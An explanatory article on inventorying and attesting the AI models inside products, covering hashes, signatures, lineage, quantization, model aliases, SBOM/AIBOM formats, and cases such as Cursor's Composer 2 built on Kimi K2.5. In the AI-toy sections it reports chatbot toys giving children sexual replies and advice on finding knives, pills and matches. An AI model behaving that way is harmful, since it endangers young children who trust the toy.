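# Inventories and attestation of the AI models inside shipped products

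## How AI models get into products, and who needs to know which ones

Phones, cameras, toys, cars and online services increasingly run AI models that their makers did not train. A toy company may rent a language model over the internet, and a camera brand may buy a person detector as a finished component. A model inventory lists the models that a product contains or calls on. Attestation is evidence, usually backed by a cryptographic signature, of what a particular machine has loaded. Regulators, business customers and owners often lack both, though all have reasons to want them.

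A model is a trained AI program made up of an architecture and weights. The architecture fixes which calculations happen in which order. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the results are good enough. A person detector for a cheap camera can work with fewer than a million weights, while large language models have hundreds of billions. Inference is the use of the finished model on new input, such as processing a picture to produce the label "person, 94%". Inference normally leaves the weights unchanged. Swapping the weights file, however, can change how a product behaves while the rest of its software stays identical.

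According to *SoK*, a survey of security research on AI in mobile apps (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model file contains the model's structure, its weights, the form of input it accepts, and extras such as a list of labels or a vocabulary. Common file extensions are .tflite, .mlmodel and .pte. Separate software, called the runtime, loads the file and passes the arithmetic to the phone's processors. The runtime needs the structure and weights, but not a record of who trained the model.

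### Routes into a product

Some models sit in firmware, the software that starts and runs a device and that usually only the maker's updates replace. In 2019 the camera brand Wyze added person detection to cameras people already owned. The detector came from another company, Xnor, ran on the camera itself and, as KnowTechie reported, arrived in a free firmware update. Plumerai's *Welcoming familiar faces. Keeping watch for strangers* (2023) advertises the same kind of arrangement to camera brands, with a model that recognises faces. One camera can hold several models, as Google's Nest cameras do according to Google's *Ask a Techspert*. The models need not be small, since some manufacturers now run generative models entirely on the camera's own processor, according to Security Sales & Integration's *How Vision System AIs Are Shifting from Classification to Understanding*.

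App developers can pack a model inside the app, so it arrives with the download from the app store. They can instead use a model that the phone's operating system supplies, which is common for speech recognition. The app then contains no weights, and an operating system update can replace the model without any action by the app's developer. The app can also download a weights file after installation, on first use or months later. An examiner who opens the app as the store delivers it will not find that model.

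All of these are embedded models, meaning the weights are stored on the device and the model runs there. A remote model runs on a server. The product collects the input, sends it in a request, and presents the response. Whoever controls the server can replace the model between requests without changing anything on the device.

### A camera with three models

A hypothetical home security camera, made of ordinary parts, illustrates most of the difficulties. A company sells the camera under its own brand. A person detector in the firmware triggers the alerts. The owner can ask the camera's app a question aloud, and the phone's own speech recogniser turns the question into text. The app sends that text, with a log of the day's alerts, to a remote language model, which writes the reply. The company buys the language model service from a contractor. The contractor took an open-weight model, whose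 weights anyone may download, adapt and build into a product, and fine-tuned it by training it further on a smaller set of examples about home security.

| Model | Where it runs | Who supplies it | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector | The camera | A component maker, through the brand | The brand, by firmware update |
| Speech recogniser | The owner's phone | The maker of the phone's operating system | The maker of the phone's operating system |
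| Language model | A rented server | The contractor | The contractor or the server's operator, at any time |

The brand trained none of the three.

### Where the knowledge drops out

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a short supply chain in which a developer provides a general model and a second firm fine-tunes it for a specialised job, then sells the result to end users as an online service. Its example is two companies that built legal assistants on OpenAI's models. The chain behind the camera is longer, and some information is lost at each handover.

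A developer that publishes open weights can count downloads, but it isn't told which products use them, so if it later discovers a flaw, it has no list of people to warn. Even developers that keep their weights on their own servers can lose track of which products use their models. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that tests toys, has warned that toymakers can ship children's products that use models intended only for adults.

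The fine-tuner then saves new files under a new name. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, an uploader can record the parent model in a metadata tag, but nobody enforces this. In the survey behind *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40.0% of the people who publish models and 45.3% of those who reuse them named undocumented base models as a critical barrier to tracing lineage, the chain of earlier models from which a model descends. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged and found that 22.2% declared a parent. The records for the rest don't show whether the model had no parent or the uploader didn't declare one.

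The model then goes to a host, the company that runs it on its servers. To save memory and time, the host may quantize the model, storing each weight with fewer bits, or compile it for a particular chip. Both steps produce different files, but as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out, customers often keep using the old name, so one name ends up referring to several sets of weights.

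On the hardware side, the maker of the person detector may deliver a sealed software library with a version number. The brand's engineers learn how to call it and how accurate it is, which is all they need to build the camera. Marketing then shortens this to "AI-powered person alerts", which is what the owner reads. None of this requires anyone to hide anything, because each company keeps the knowledge its own job requires. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes the result, in which the parties cannot necessarily see how one another's components behave and none can see the whole chain.

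In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo on AI inventories, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) propose recording a model's supplier separately from its origin. The supplier is whoever the buyer got the model from, and the origin is the organisation that created it. For the camera's language model, the brand can immediately list the contractor as the supplier but may not know the origin. Friedman and Leiserson want companies to record such gaps as "known unknowns", which would at least distinguish a brand that asked and got no answer from one that never asked.

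### Four questions that sound like one

"Which model does this product use?" can mean four things: which model the company declared on the box or in a privacy policy, which model it released (the exact files it approved and shipped under a version number), which model is installed on a particular unit, or which model produced a particular answer.

Toy makers and model developers can seem to disagree about which model a talking toy uses. Alilo, which makes a talking plastic bunny, names OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the toy's box, as WSB-TV found when its reporters tested one. But an OpenAI spokesperson told NBC News in December 2025 that Alilo was not a customer, according to *AI toys for kids* (2025), a blog post that reproduces the NBC report. In the same report, the chief executive of FoloToy, the Singapore company that makes a teddy bear called Kumma, said that its products now ran partly on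 GPT-5, while OpenAI said that FoloToy was still banned. A reseller could explain each pair of statements, as could a toy running a different model. Both companies have named a model, but an outsider still cannot tell which one their toys use.

For the camera's person detector, the four answers might all differ. The brand's website advertises "Person Detection 3". The current firmware, version 5.1, contains one specific weights file. A customer's camera that has been offline since March still holds the file from version 4.8. When that camera comes back online, its next alert may come from a larger model on a server, where the brand now double-checks doubtful pictures. A complete and accurate inventory of version 5.1 would show only what the brand released. Friedman and Leiserson concede that the inventories they propose have this limit, because a list of components cannot fully capture the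 state of a system at a given moment.

Inspecting a product does not show which remote model it uses, because the weights are on the host's machines. The host may keep several models there and send easy requests to one that is cheaper to run. Only the people running the server can observe which model answered.

### Who needs to know, and why

A regulator organising a recall needs to know which products contain which AI models. In November 2026 the UK government was investigating a plush bunny, marketed for toddlers, that had given sexualised replies. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) counted it among at least 28 chatbot toys on sale in the country with no evidence of safety testing. When a battery is faulty, an investigator can ask which other products contain the same part. Here, the investigator would need to know how many of the other toys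 call the same model, which a list of product names does not show. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported that later that month, in the United States, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled toys that a watchdog report had flagged. Removing those listings does not remove other brands' toys that use the same model, or recover toys already sold.

Known security flaws require the same tracing over a much wider area. Nguyen and colleagues follow one model, a sentiment classifier called distilbert-student with more than 655,000 downloads. A scanner flagged it because its file format can carry instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file. The model's name appeared in 449 public code repositories and 82 publicly accessible web applications. Five of the repositories ship ready-to-run software packages that contain the model. Other people had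 fine-tuned it into 24 further models, only four of which had moved to a safer format. These counts may overstate the model's use, because a mention in code does not prove that anybody runs it. The most frequently mentioned model in the whole study was a dummy for software tests. The counts may also be incomplete, because the search matched exact names and would miss a copy that someone had renamed before putting it into a product.

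Business customers need to know about the licences of the models inside a product. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. One chain ends in ai-gradio, an open-source application that integrates a SOLAR model whose licence forbids commercial use. The application declares no licence, so a company that builds on it would see no sign of the restriction. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence that limits how people may use it. Of the 321 applications that use StarCoder and declare a licence, 314 declare one without those limits. Licences of this family prohibit uses such as surveillance, which a maker of security cameras would want to know. The comparison used licence labels, not the full legal texts. It also covered only models whose publishers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face,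 so it is unknown whether licence terms are lost more or less often among the other 93%.

A model's country of origin can matter as much as its licence. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes a House report that recommends barring China-developed models from federal contract work. If Congress acted on that recommendation, a federal contractor that bought the camera would have to find out which open-weight model the language service was built from.

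A safety test covers only one version of a product, which is a problem for users. PIRG found in 2025 that FoloToy's teddy bear, Kumma, would talk at length about sex and tell a child where to find knives and matches. OpenAI told reporters it had suspended FoloToy's access, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped sales for a time and strengthened the bear's safeguards. In PIRG's 2026 tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Alilo's bunny failed for the second year running. The testers also found it less clear than before which model was behind the conversations, according to *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (2026) by Pendley, a trial lawyer. Pendley argues that a bear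 bought in November could be a substantially different product by February, and wants a new safety evaluation whenever a toymaker switches AI providers.

The bear's behavior is what counts, and testers can repeat PIRG's test without a model number. But someone has to know when to repeat it, and the model's identity can help by showing that last year's test was of a different model. Knowing the model wouldn't be enough by itself, since a toymaker can change the filters and instructions around a model without changing its weights.

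### Hashes and signatures

Nguyen and colleagues also looked at how programmers load the flagged models and found that none of the recurring patterns included code to check where a model came from. Two old cryptographic tools make such checks possible.

A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file gives the same value on every machine, but changing a single bit changes the value completely. For example, "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit in the usual computer encoding, and their SHA-256 values begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 value. So if the camera brand has the correct hash of a weights file from a source it trusts, it can download the file from anywhere and check whether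 it is the right one. A hash is more dependable than a name for this, because two models can share a name.

Comparing hashes shows whether two model files are identical, but not how much or in what way they differ. If the brand's copy does not match, the cause may be a single altered weight, a quantized version of the right model, or another model altogether.

The checker also needs a trustworthy source for the correct hash, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can probably replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature addresses this problem. The signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that file. Forging a signature without the private key is impractical. The checker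 still needs to know that the public key belongs to the right company. A certificate commonly establishes this, through a statement signed by a third party that ties the key to a name.

A valid signature proves that whoever held the key signed exactly these bytes. If the contractor signs a note saying that its language model descends from a particular open-weight model, the claim may still be false. The brand's signature on firmware 4.8 also remains valid after 5.1 comes out, even if 4.8 has a serious flaw, so a camera that checks only signatures will accept the old version again. Signing 5.1 establishes what the brand released, but doesn't show what the camera in the garage has loaded. To learn that, somebody must get the camera to hash its own software and report the result, and must have some reason to believe the report.

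## When two copies count as the same model

Suppose the camera in the garage reports a hash of its person detector, and the hash differs from the one the brand published. The camera may still have the right model. To know whether anything has gone wrong, the brand has to decide what it means by "the same model", and people use at least four standards.

Two copies are the same model under the label standard if they have the same name and version number. The file standard requires their weights files to match bit for bit. The lineage standard requires only that one copy descends from the other or that both descend from a common ancestor. The behaviour standard requires the copies to give the same answers to the same inputs, or answers close enough for the purpose at hand. Statistical tests can measure how close the answers are.

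Each standard suits a different job. A shopper comparing two boxes uses the labels. An engineer who suspects tampering, or who wants to repeat a safety test on exactly the same software, needs matching files. A lawyer or a security team asks about lineage, because a model inherits licence terms and flaws from the models it derives from. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) were concerned with lineage when they warned that companies can download a Chinese model once, rename it and pass it into other products. A parent deciding whether a toy is safe cares about how the model behaves.

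The number of models counted depends on the choice of standard. DoorDash told the two committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A family can contain many versions and sizes, so a count of distinct weights files could be much higher.

If A and B have the same label or file, and so do B and C, then A and C match too. This doesn't always hold for behaviour, because small differences can add up. If the camera brand accepts any update that changes fewer than 1% of the detector's alerts, ten accepted updates could together change almost 10% of them. A tester therefore has to compare each new version with the one originally approved, not only with its predecessor. It doesn't always hold for lineage either, because a merged model is related to both its parents, which may be unrelated to each other.

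### Four weights in three files

A toy model has four weights: 0.73, -0.41, 1.27 and 0.05. One file stores them as decimals. A second file stores the integers 73, -41, 127 and 5, along with a scale of 0.01. Software that opens the second file multiplies each integer by the scale to get the original values. The two files contain different bytes, however, so their hashes differ. Nobody can tell from the hashes alone that the files hold the same weights, but someone who has both files and understands both formats can convert one and compare the values.

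The integers save space because a whole number between -128 and 127 fits into eight bits, whereas developers usually train models with 16 or 32 bits per weight. The scale of 0.01 maps the largest weight, 1.27, to 127. Rounding loses nothing in this example because every weight has just two decimal places. If the first weight had been 0.7342, the second file would still contain 73, and the last two digits would be lost.

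Squeezing the weights into four bits loses much more. Four bits can represent only the whole numbers from -8 to 7. With a scale of 0.2 and rounding to the nearest integer, the model becomes:

| Original weight | 8-bit integer (scale 0.01) | Value recovered | 4-bit integer (scale 0.2) | Value recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 73 | 0.73 | 4 | 0.8 |
| -0.41 | -41 | -0.41 | -2 | -0.4 |
| 1.27 | 127 | 1.27 | 6 | 1.2 |
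| 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the model multiplies four inputs by these weights, adds up the results and raises an alert if the total exceeds 0.3. With inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1, the original total is 1.64 and the four-bit total is 1.6, so both versions raise an alert. With inputs of 0, 0, 0 and 10, the totals are 0.5 and 0, so only the original raises an alert. A short test could easily miss inputs on which the two versions differ like this.

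Nobody can undo the rounding, because a weight of 0.75 would also have become 4. But a checker who has the original file and knows the exact conversion settings can repeat the conversion and compare hashes, if the conversion software produces the same bytes every time.

Other routine steps also produce copies that match by one standard but not another. A compiler rearranges the weights to suit a particular chip and may combine neighbouring calculations, so that multiplying by 0.73 and then by 2 becomes a single multiplication by 1.46. Compiling the same model for two chips therefore produces two different files that behave nearly the same. Packaging alone can also make the files differ, as with some Apple model bundles that contain identical weights in different files. Encryption keeps competitors from reading the weights, but it also changes the file's hash. Most encryption software mixes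 in a new random value each time, so encrypting one file twice gives two different hashes, and only a hash taken after decryption identifies the weights.

An adapter causes the opposite problem. It is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a larger model's results without changing the larger model's file. An adapter for the four-weight model might add 0.30 to the last weight, making it 0.35. An inspector who hashed only the main file would find a match and miss the change.

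On-device personalisation adjusts the model's weights as the owner uses the product, so each unit ends up with its own weights and no published hash matches them. If the maker freezes the original file and stores the personal changes separately, as an adapter, the published hash can still verify the original file.

Even identical weights can behave differently on different software. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in a model from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. The model has 1.04 trillion weights, divided into groups called experts. For each piece of text, a router selects experts with about 32 billion active weights in total, and a tiny difference in rounding can make the router choose a different expert. Cursor used one program for training and another for generating answers, so it recorded which experts the answering program chose and made the training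 program use the same ones.

### Composer 2

Cursor launched that model, Composer 2, on 19 March 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) attributed the model's better scores to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large body of text, in this case mostly code. Cursor did not name the existing model.

A developer who posts as Fynn found it within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and shows the requests passing through. VentureBeat reported that one request contained the model identifier accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast. Anysphere makes Cursor, and Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. The "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives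 rewards for good results. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and quickly blocked it for Composer 2 as well. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model.

The identifier alone was weak evidence, because it was a label that someone at Anysphere had typed and Fynn never saw the weights. The companies themselves confirmed the connection. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, acknowledged it, and co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a message that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said that Kimi K2.5 provided "the foundation". Cursor's technical report also names the base model, but Cursor finished the report after the admission, since it cites a web page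 that the team opened on 24 March. The launch post still didn't name Kimi in early April.

So Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 share a lineage but have different labels. Their files also differ, because Cursor's training could change every weight and Cursor added new layers that help the model produce text faster. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. On CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' working sessions, Composer 2 scored 61.3 and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, Composer 2 scored 61.7 and Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor ran it and 73.0 by Moonshot's own figures, which would leave almost no difference. All three tests cover coding, which Cursor trained for, so they don't show whether Composer 2 still behaves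 like Kimi K2.5 elsewhere, for example on politically sensitive questions.

Robinson also said that the base accounted for about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model, and Cursor's training for the rest. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) and VentureBeat report the figure this way, while The Decoder describes it as a quarter of the pretraining. Either way, a share of compute doesn't show how much each company's training changed the model. If a developer trained the four-weight model for 1,000 rounds, and a second company then spent 3,000 rounds moving the first weight from 0.73 to 0.74, the second company would have done three quarters of the computing and changed almost nothing. Composer 2's scores suggest that Cursor's training achieved far more than that.

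#### Would "built in-house" have been false?

Cursor did not use those words for Composer 2 in its launch post. The closest it came was "our in-house models", in a funding announcement four months earlier, before Composer 2 existed (quoted in fmerian, 2025, *Cursor announced Series D raising $2.3B at a $29.3B valuation*). But many companies describe their models this way, so the case is a useful test of the phrase.

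On one view, calling Cursor's model "in-house" would have been false, because Moonshot designed most of the architecture and trained the weights Cursor started from. A federal contractor trying to avoid Chinese models, or a lawyer checking licences, would have taken "in-house" to mean that no other developer was involved, and would have stopped looking.

On another view, the claim would have been true. Cursor's staff chose the data, ran most of the training and produced weights that no other company had. Those weights scored much higher on the tasks Cursor's customers care about. The Decoder points out that building on a strong open model is common practice and often the smarter choice. It objects to shipping someone else's base model under your own brand without mentioning it.

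The two views use different standards, so more facts about the training would not settle the disagreement. The short label "Trained in-house from Kimi K2.5" would satisfy both sides. Cursor has since written something close to it in *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026), which says that the company built the new version on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, or saved set of weights, and is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. If Cursor also sells that model as Composer, customers will see the same name on models with different origins. By November, Cursor was considering dropping Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026).

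#### What the licence required

Moonshot releases Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. A user quoted the modification in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. It requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display "Kimi K2.5" on its user interface, even if the product uses only a derivative of the model.

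Cursor reportedly has about a million daily users, far below the first threshold, but exceeding either threshold is enough. In the announcement that fmerian quotes, Cursor said it had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, which is about $83 million a month, or four times the limit. The public licence would therefore have required Cursor to show the name in the product itself, not just in a blog post. VentureBeat raises the possibility that Cursor was not meeting this requirement. However, Moonshot described Cursor's access, through the hosting company Fireworks AI, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. A private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, and Moonshot's message does not give the terms of this one, so outsiders cannot conclude that Cursor broke the terms that applied to it.

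The clause covers derivatives, so a company can't escape it by renaming the model. But it exempts smaller companies from displaying the model's name, so the home camera brand could run its assistant on a fine-tuned Kimi without ever showing it. Intermediaries can also omit the clause. SourceForge's *Kimi K2.5*, a mirror of the project, gives the licence as "MIT License". NVIDIA also hosts the model, but its page names Kimi K2.5, states that a third party developed it, and lists the modified licence next to NVIDIA's own terms.

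Moonshot went further with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that a company selling access to models must now sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot would then know which large hosts use its model, but the hosts' customers wouldn't learn this from the requirement alone.

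### A bear whose model changed on the server

With Composer 2, outsiders eventually learned the answer. FoloToy's teddy bear, Kumma, is a harder case, because its language model runs on a server.

FoloToy's teddy bear, Kumma, used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default when it gave some of its worst answers in the autumn of 2025, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. Owners could choose another model through a web portal, including Mistral, from the French company of that name. Landymore attributes the explicit sexual conversations to PIRG's tests with GPT-4o, and the tips on finding knives, pills and matches to its tests with Mistral. News reports often presented all of these as failings of one bear. When OpenAI suspended FoloToy in mid-November, it cut off only one of the two models that had failed.

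Which model the bear used after the suspension remains unconfirmed. Soon after the suspension, AFP checked FoloToy's website and found the bear still on sale for $99, now with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Later in November, after FoloToy had announced that it was restarting sales, Landymore found GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking among the options in the portal. It was unclear which model the bear used by default, and neither FoloToy nor OpenAI answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had restored access. Particle News' *AI teddy bear returns to sale* noted the conflict between the accounts. FoloToy and OpenAI's conflicting statements in December, described earlier, did not resolve it.

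These reports don't necessarily contradict each other. Coze is a platform, not a model. A menu entry doesn't prove that the listed model produces the responses, and two owners could have chosen different options. To settle the question, an investigator would need request logs from FoloToy's servers or account records from its suppliers.

If FoloToy switched models only on its servers, a bear's firmware hash and the name on its label would have been the same in October and December, while its behaviour could have changed completely. Better behaviour would not have shown that the model had changed, because FoloToy said it had also tightened its safety rules.

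### Names that a provider can repoint

A product that uses a remote model normally includes a model name in each request. The server looks up that name in a table and runs the model with the weights and settings listed there. Some names are aliases, such as a hypothetical "home-assistant-latest", which the provider intends to point to new versions as they arrive. Others refer to a dated version that the provider promises not to change. If the camera's app requests the alias, the provider can switch it to a different model by changing one row of the table, even though the app's requests stay the same. Unless the provider announces the change, the brand may learn of it only from customers' complaints.

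Composer 2 had at least two names. Customers saw "Composer 2", while the request that Fynn intercepted carried a longer identifier containing "0317", which looks like a date two days before the launch. Cursor could attach the public name to a later build without changing anything its customers see. In an April 2026 letter, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the CCP asked Anysphere what it was doing to tell customers the identity and country of origin of every model at the moment the model processes their data. Such a notice would address this gap, but it would still be the company's own statement.

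Aliases can also make one model look like two. Moonshot's service offers K2.7 Code and a "highspeed" version under separate names, but both use the same checkpoint and differ only in serving configuration, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Kimi (Moonshot AI)*.

A customer that requests a dated version gets more stability but no proof that the weights are unchanged, since a host can still quantize them and keep the same name.

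### When "the model" is too narrow

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the user's words, such as "You are a friendly bear talking to a small child." A filter blocks certain requests or answers. A router sends each request to one of several models. Changing any of these can alter what the user experiences without changing any model's weights.

Moonshot AI kept the name Kimi K2.5 when it removed the model's default system prompt on 29 January. According to the changelog in a copy of the *Kimi K2.5* (2026) model page, which another account had uploaded to Hugging Face, the developers made this change because the prompt could confuse users and cause unexpected behaviour.

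Cursor's test results give some idea of how much the software around a model affects its scores. Besides the two scores for Kimi K2.5, Cursor's report gives two Terminal-Bench scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 66.5 in Cursor's harness (the software that gives a model tools and instructions) and 75.1 as reported by OpenAI. Part of the gap arose because OpenAI's safety system refused five of the tasks and Cursor scored each refusal as zero. Differences in effort settings or scoring may explain some of the rest, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the harness alone. For each of its own evaluations, Cursor fixes the version of its production servers and application as well as the weights, so that the model behaves as it would for customers.

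The model is usually the right unit for questions about a licence, a country of origin or malicious code in a weights file. But when the question is whether a toy bear is safe for a four-year-old, the unit also has to include the prompt, the filters and the routing rules. If the router sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, a safety test that asks only easy questions will not test the large model.

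### The minimum set of facts

A useful record has to let different people apply different standards. For the home security camera, it would need at least the following.

| Fact | Person detector on the camera | Language model on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, model name and exact version | The component maker and its release number | The contractor and a dated version, not an alias |
| Earlier models it descends from, with versions | Any parent model, or "unknown" | The open-weight model that the contractor fine-tuned |
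| Hash of every weights file, including adapters | The file in firmware 5.1, taken after decryption | The files that the host loads |
| Changes since the developer's release | Number format and compiler settings | Number format and any further training |
| Where and when the product used it | Units running firmware 5.1, with dates | The host's name, with start and end dates |

The G7 cybersecurity agencies have proposed their own fields for describing a model, and several overlap with these. If a device personalises its weights, the hash should be of the starting file, with a note that later changes are expected. If a router chooses between several models, each model needs its own column, and the product has to log which one produced each answer.

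Anyone concerned with how a product behaves also needs version numbers for the system prompt, the filters and the routing rules. A company that wants to keep its prompt secret can publish the prompt's hash, so testers can tell when the wording has changed without seeing it.

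## Bills of materials for software and AI

Manufacturers keep a bill of materials, a list of every part in a product, and can use it to work out what to recall when a part is faulty. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a similar list for a program, in a format that a computer can search. Most programs contain components that other people wrote, and those contain further components, so the list can run to thousands of entries. When somebody finds a flaw in a component, a customer with SBOMs for its products can search them for the component's name instead of writing to every supplier. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models and the data behind them. In principle, it could hold most of the facts in the camera table above.

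The idea of a software bill of materials (SBOM) comes from manufacturing, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) formally defined it in 2018, according to *TAIBOM* (2025). An executive order in May 2021 directed NTIA to publish the minimum contents of an SBOM, and NTIA did so that July. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, replaced NTIA's list with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which it wrote with 17 partner agencies from around the world. For each component, the new list includes a name, version, producer, identifier, licence and hash, and a record of its dependencies on other components.

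An SBOM can meet all these expectations and still leave out the AI model. CISA lets authors exclude files that are not code, and a model's weights file is almost entirely numbers. A careful author would include the model anyway, since CISA counts AI systems among the possible components. CISA adds no fields for AI and refers readers to separate guidance from the G7 countries.

### How the two formats describe a model

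Most SBOMs use either SPDX, which the Linux Foundation hosts, or CycloneDX, which the security foundation OWASP develops. Both formats began with ordinary software but now have places to record trained models, fine-tuned versions and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, a 2025 paper, argues, however, that SBOM standards cannot meaningfully capture these.

Every component in CycloneDX has a type, such as "device", "firmware" or "machine-learning-model". The CycloneDX reference recommends listing a device and its firmware as separate components, so the home security camera would appear as a device, with firmware 5.1 as a second component and the person detector as a third. A model's entry can also have a "pedigree" that lists its ancestors. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives the example of a text-to-speech model whose pedigree lists an earlier model, base-phoneme-model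 0.9.0, and links to that model's documentation.

If the contractor wrote an entry for the camera's language model, the core of it might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "home-security-assistant",
  "version": "2.3",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "(64 digits and letters)" }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
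        "name": "open-base-model",
        "version": "1.0"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

A security team that learned of a flaw in open-base-model could search thousands of such files for the name, as long as every author had spelled it the same way. CycloneDX requires only the type and the name, so the contractor could delete the hash and the pedigree and still have a valid entry. The contractor could also name the wrong ancestor, because validation software checks the entry's format but not its accuracy.

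SPDX 3.0 arranges the same information differently. It has a package type for AI models and stores each link between two items as a separate record, with a label such as "descendantOf" or "trainedOn". Either format can record that the contractor's model descends from an open-weight one. Guidance on how to do this is recent. OWASP published the first edition of its *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* in March 2026.

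### Model cards and registers of AI uses

An AIBOM for a product lists the models in that product. It differs from a model card, in which developers describe a model's purpose, training data, test results and known limitations. The card for an open-weight model is the same whether the model is used in a coding tool or a camera. An AIBOM can include model cards, because a CycloneDX entry for a model can contain one.

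Many companies also keep an internal register of their AI uses, organised by purpose. The camera brand's register might have entries for "answering owners' questions about alerts" and "drafting job adverts", although the second is not part of any shipped product. The person detector might be missing because the engineers think of it as a camera feature. One language model could also appear under five uses with no record that it is the same model. A register like this helps a company decide who is responsible for each use, but a regulator couldn't use it to find which products contain a flawed model.

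The term AIBOM is also used more loosely for a machine-readable description of a single model that isn't part of a product. The largest study of AIBOMs, discussed below, measured this kind.

### The G7 agencies' list

In June 2025 the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published an outline of an "SBOM for AI", which Germany's agency, the BSI, presents in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group followed with a detailed list of "minimum elements" in seven clusters on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. These supplement the ordinary SBOM elements, since an AI system is also software.

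| Cluster | Elements | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole product, including its components and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model in the product |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The data used to train and test the models |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
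| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known flaws |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

These add up to 50 elements, though Friedman and Leiserson count 48. Six pieces of information matter most for identifying a model.

**Name.** The producer chooses the model's name and may list alternatives. The camera brand could enter both "Person Detection 3" and the component maker's name for the same model.

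The **identifier** is a key for looking up the model in a database, and it should be machine-readable. It might be a package address in a standard form or a code from the system where the developers store their files. An author who has several identifiers for the model should include them all.

The author enters the producer's own version number in the version field, or "unknown" if the producer doesn't give one. An alias such as "home-assistant-latest" doesn't count as a version.

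The **producer** is the model's originator, not a shop or website that distributes it. The G7 list accepts several producers and mentions companies involved in the original training or in fine-tuning, so an author could enter both the contractor and the developer of the open-weight model. CISA allows only one producer per component. To follow both the G7 list and CISA, an author could name the contractor as the producer, list the open-weight model as a separate component, and record that the first derives from the second.

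Lineage shares the "Model description" element with the model's capabilities and limitations. The guidance says lineage can include the model that a developer fine-tuned or distilled (distilling means training a new model on the outputs of an older one). But a developer could describe capabilities at length, leave out the parent model, and still appear to have filled in the element. A search program would also have to find the parent's name in prose. Friedman and Leiserson make lineage a separate field.

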